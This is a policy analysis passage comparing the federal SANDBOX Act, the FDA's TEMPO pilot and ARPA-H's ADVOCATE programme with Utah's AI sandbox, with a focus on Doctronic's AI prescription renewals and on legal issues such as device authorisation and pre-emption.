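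### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 10 September 2025 to create a federal sandbox. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (the science office) would run it. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), sets out this procedure:

1. A company lists the federal rules it wants relaxed and explains why the benefits outweigh the risks to health, safety, property and fair dealing.
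2. The science office has 14 days to send the application to every agency responsible for those rules.
3. Each agency has 90 days to approve or refuse, and may ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, the science office presumes that it has no objection.
4. A company can appeal a refusal to the director of the science office, who has 60 days to decide and can overrule the agency.
5. The company signs a written agreement on how it will limit the risks, and only then does the waiver take effect.

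With an extension and an appeal, the government would have up to 194 days to decide, not counting the time the company takes to write its appeal. The director could also propose a waiver that no company has requested, and companies could then apply to use it.

| | SANDBOX Act | Utah's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| What it can relax | Federal agencies' rules and guidance | State rules named in the agreement |
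| If the responsible agency refuses | The science office can overrule it on appeal | There is no agreement, because the agency's head must sign |
| Longest term | Ten years, in five two-year terms | Three years, in terms of up to 12 months |
| Renewal | Required unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is in breach | At the AI office's discretion |
| Ending relief early | If the company fails to correct a breach, normally within 30 days | At any time, for any reason |
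| Deadline for reporting harm | 72 hours | None in Doctronic's contract; 24 hours for severe events in care pathway pilots |

The federal scheme would be better than Doctronic's contract at reporting injuries but much worse at responding to them. If an AI harmed patients while its maker obeyed every term of the agreement, the science office would have no express power to revoke the waiver. It could refuse to renew the waiver because circumstances had changed, but the next renewal might be almost two years away.

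Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* objected that the bill would grant waivers automatically when an agency missed its deadline. That slightly overstates the effect, since the science office "may proceed" but does not have to, and the company still needs a written agreement. The group's wider complaint that the bill would weaken agencies is sound, because an FDA reviewer who thought an AI unsafe could be overruled on appeal by an office whose job under the bill includes promoting AI.

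Public Citizen also described the bill as corporate immunity. The immunity covers federal enforcement of the waived rules. Consumers could still sue for their actual losses or ask a court to stop the harm, and companies would have to tell them about these rights.

Unlike Utah's act, the bill also provides a way to change rules permanently after successful trials. Each year, the science office would send Congress a list of rules that companies had operated safely without, and Congress could repeal or amend them through a fast-track vote. The programme would end after 12 years.

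Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee published endorsements of the bill from academics, policy experts and technology companies in *WTAS*, but the bill has not advanced. LegisLetter's *S. 2750* lists the latest action as the bill's referral to committee on the day Cruz introduced it.

### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

The FDA has started its own pilot without waiting for Congress. It began taking applications for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) on 2 January 2026, four days before Utah announced the Doctronic agreement. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes a method much like Utah's, in which the agency promises not to enforce certain requirements while a company collects data on its product.

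The main requirement the agency may set aside is authorisation before a device goes on the market. It may also set aside its rules on informed consent and ethics committee review. In return, it expects companies to report how their devices perform and eventually to apply for ordinary authorisation. A company therefore knows what should follow the trial, unlike Doctronic in Utah.

TEMPO is tied to ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare programme that pays digital health companies according to patients' results. Officials extended ACCESS to more chronic conditions in September (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). The FDA plans to choose about 40 companies for TEMPO, about ten in each of four clinical areas. These areas include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes and depression, and Doctronic's AI may renew drugs for all these conditions.

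Doctronic would still be an awkward candidate for TEMPO. A device in the program must support clinician-supervised care and must not pose a potential for serious risk. The first phase of Doctronic's pilot might meet the supervision requirement, but the company designed its software to work without a physician's approval. The FDA's promise also applies only to care that ACCESS is expected to cover, so it would not protect a $4 renewal that a patient pays for in cash.

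The first company in the pilot, Dexcom, is doing something much less contentious. Its programme monitors blood sugar and gives advice on managing it. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) announced the selection on 22 July and said the agency had not yet evaluated whether the device is effective for that use.

### ADVOCATE and AI for heart patients

A second federal programme, ADVOCATE, is closer to Doctronic's work and more ambitious. ARPA-H, a research agency within the federal health department, launched it on 13 January 2026, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). The agency wants an AI that can write and change prescriptions for people with heart failure or a previous heart attack. Doctronic's AI is not allowed to change doses, but treating heart failure often requires raising them in steps while monitoring the patient's blood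 pressure and kidney function.

ARPA-H has since chosen three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, to build competing versions. Updoc's design separates the patient-facing software from a set of clinician-written rules that checks every action before the AI carries it out. Stanford University will build a second AI to supervise the first. The programme will cost $62.7 million over four years, and the companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts.

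ARPA-H's program has a stronger evaluation than any of Utah's pilots. At the outset, the agency hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to assess both technical performance and patients' outcomes. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, plans to run the AI first in "shadow mode", where nobody acts on its recommendations, and then in randomised trials, which could supply the comparison group that Utah lacks. But this route is slow, because the application is due after two years and the FDA's review only starts then.

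The FDA is also considering how to regulate this kind of product in general. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, it proposed judging risk by how independently the software acts and how badly an error could hurt someone. Under that approach, an AI that renewed apixaban alone would face much closer scrutiny than one that suggested an allergy drug to a physician. ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, endorsed the idea (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

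The group also asked the FDA to compare an AI with the care a patient would realistically get without it, which may be a wait of several months or no care. That test is fair for someone who has no doctor, but for a patient whose clinic would have renewed the drug the next day, it would favour the clinic. The FDA would therefore have to know which patients the AI serves.

### Utah as an example for both sides

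The Trump administration wants one national standard. It argued in its order that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. Technology investors and Cruz, who championed the moratorium in the Senate, broadly agree.

Opposition to federal pre-emption of state AI laws crosses party lines. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, had twice failed to get "AI Amnesty" into must-pass legislation and was now misleading the president on pre-emption (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025). Progressive groups such as the Center for American Progress also oppose pre-emption. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, has promoted the state's AI programmes while opposing federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

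Cruz uses Utah as a model. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites the state's 2020 legal-services sandbox and its 2021 sandbox for all industries. These are precedents for the method, but they are weak evidence that it works because the legal sandbox's effect on access to justice is unproven.

Defenders of state control can point to how quickly Utah acted and corrected its mistakes. The state started testing AI renewals without waiting for Congress, and within six months of the announcement it had removed a risky heart drug from the formulary and made Doctronic change its terms on liability. A national programme might have taken longer to correct the same mistakes, and they would have affected patients across the country. But a federal agency with specialist reviewers might have caught some of them before the launch.

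The two sides are closer on sandboxes than on pre-emption. Cruz's bill would have the science office share information with state programmes and accept joint applications from companies that need relief from both federal and state rules. ATA Action has also asked for federal-state sandboxes.

### What a federal waiver would change for Doctronic

From the federal government, Doctronic most needs a promise that the FDA will not require authorisation for its AI during a trial. This would remove the immediate risk that the agency treats the software as an illegal device. It could also help the company enter the Texas sandbox, where applicants must prove that they comply with federal laws on AI.

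The SANDBOX Act would help Doctronic less than its name suggests, because its waivers would cover agencies' rules and guidance but not statutes. The basic requirement for device authorisation is statutory, and so is section 503(b), which requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law". A waiver could relax the FDA's detailed procedures but would leave both requirements in place.

TEMPO addresses the authorisation requirement, but its published terms cover devices, not prescriptions. A pharmacy that filled an AI's order would still face legal risk under section 503(b). Congress could remove that risk by passing the Healthy Technology Act, but the bill would let an AI prescribe only in states that authorise it by statute.

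Full FDA approval could also limit injured patients' ability to sue, which a temporary waiver probably would not. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state injury claims over devices that have passed the agency's most demanding review. Most devices reach the market through easier routes that give their makers much less protection. If Doctronic's AI passed the most demanding review, a patient like Ellen could have a harder time suing over its design.

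States would keep most of their other powers under any of these arrangements. They would still license and discipline the physicians whose names appear on the orders, regulate the pharmacists who fill them and decide most malpractice claims. Even with a promise from the FDA, Doctronic could face a charge of unlicensed practice in Utah if lawmakers let the sandbox lapse on 1 July 2027 without replacing it.
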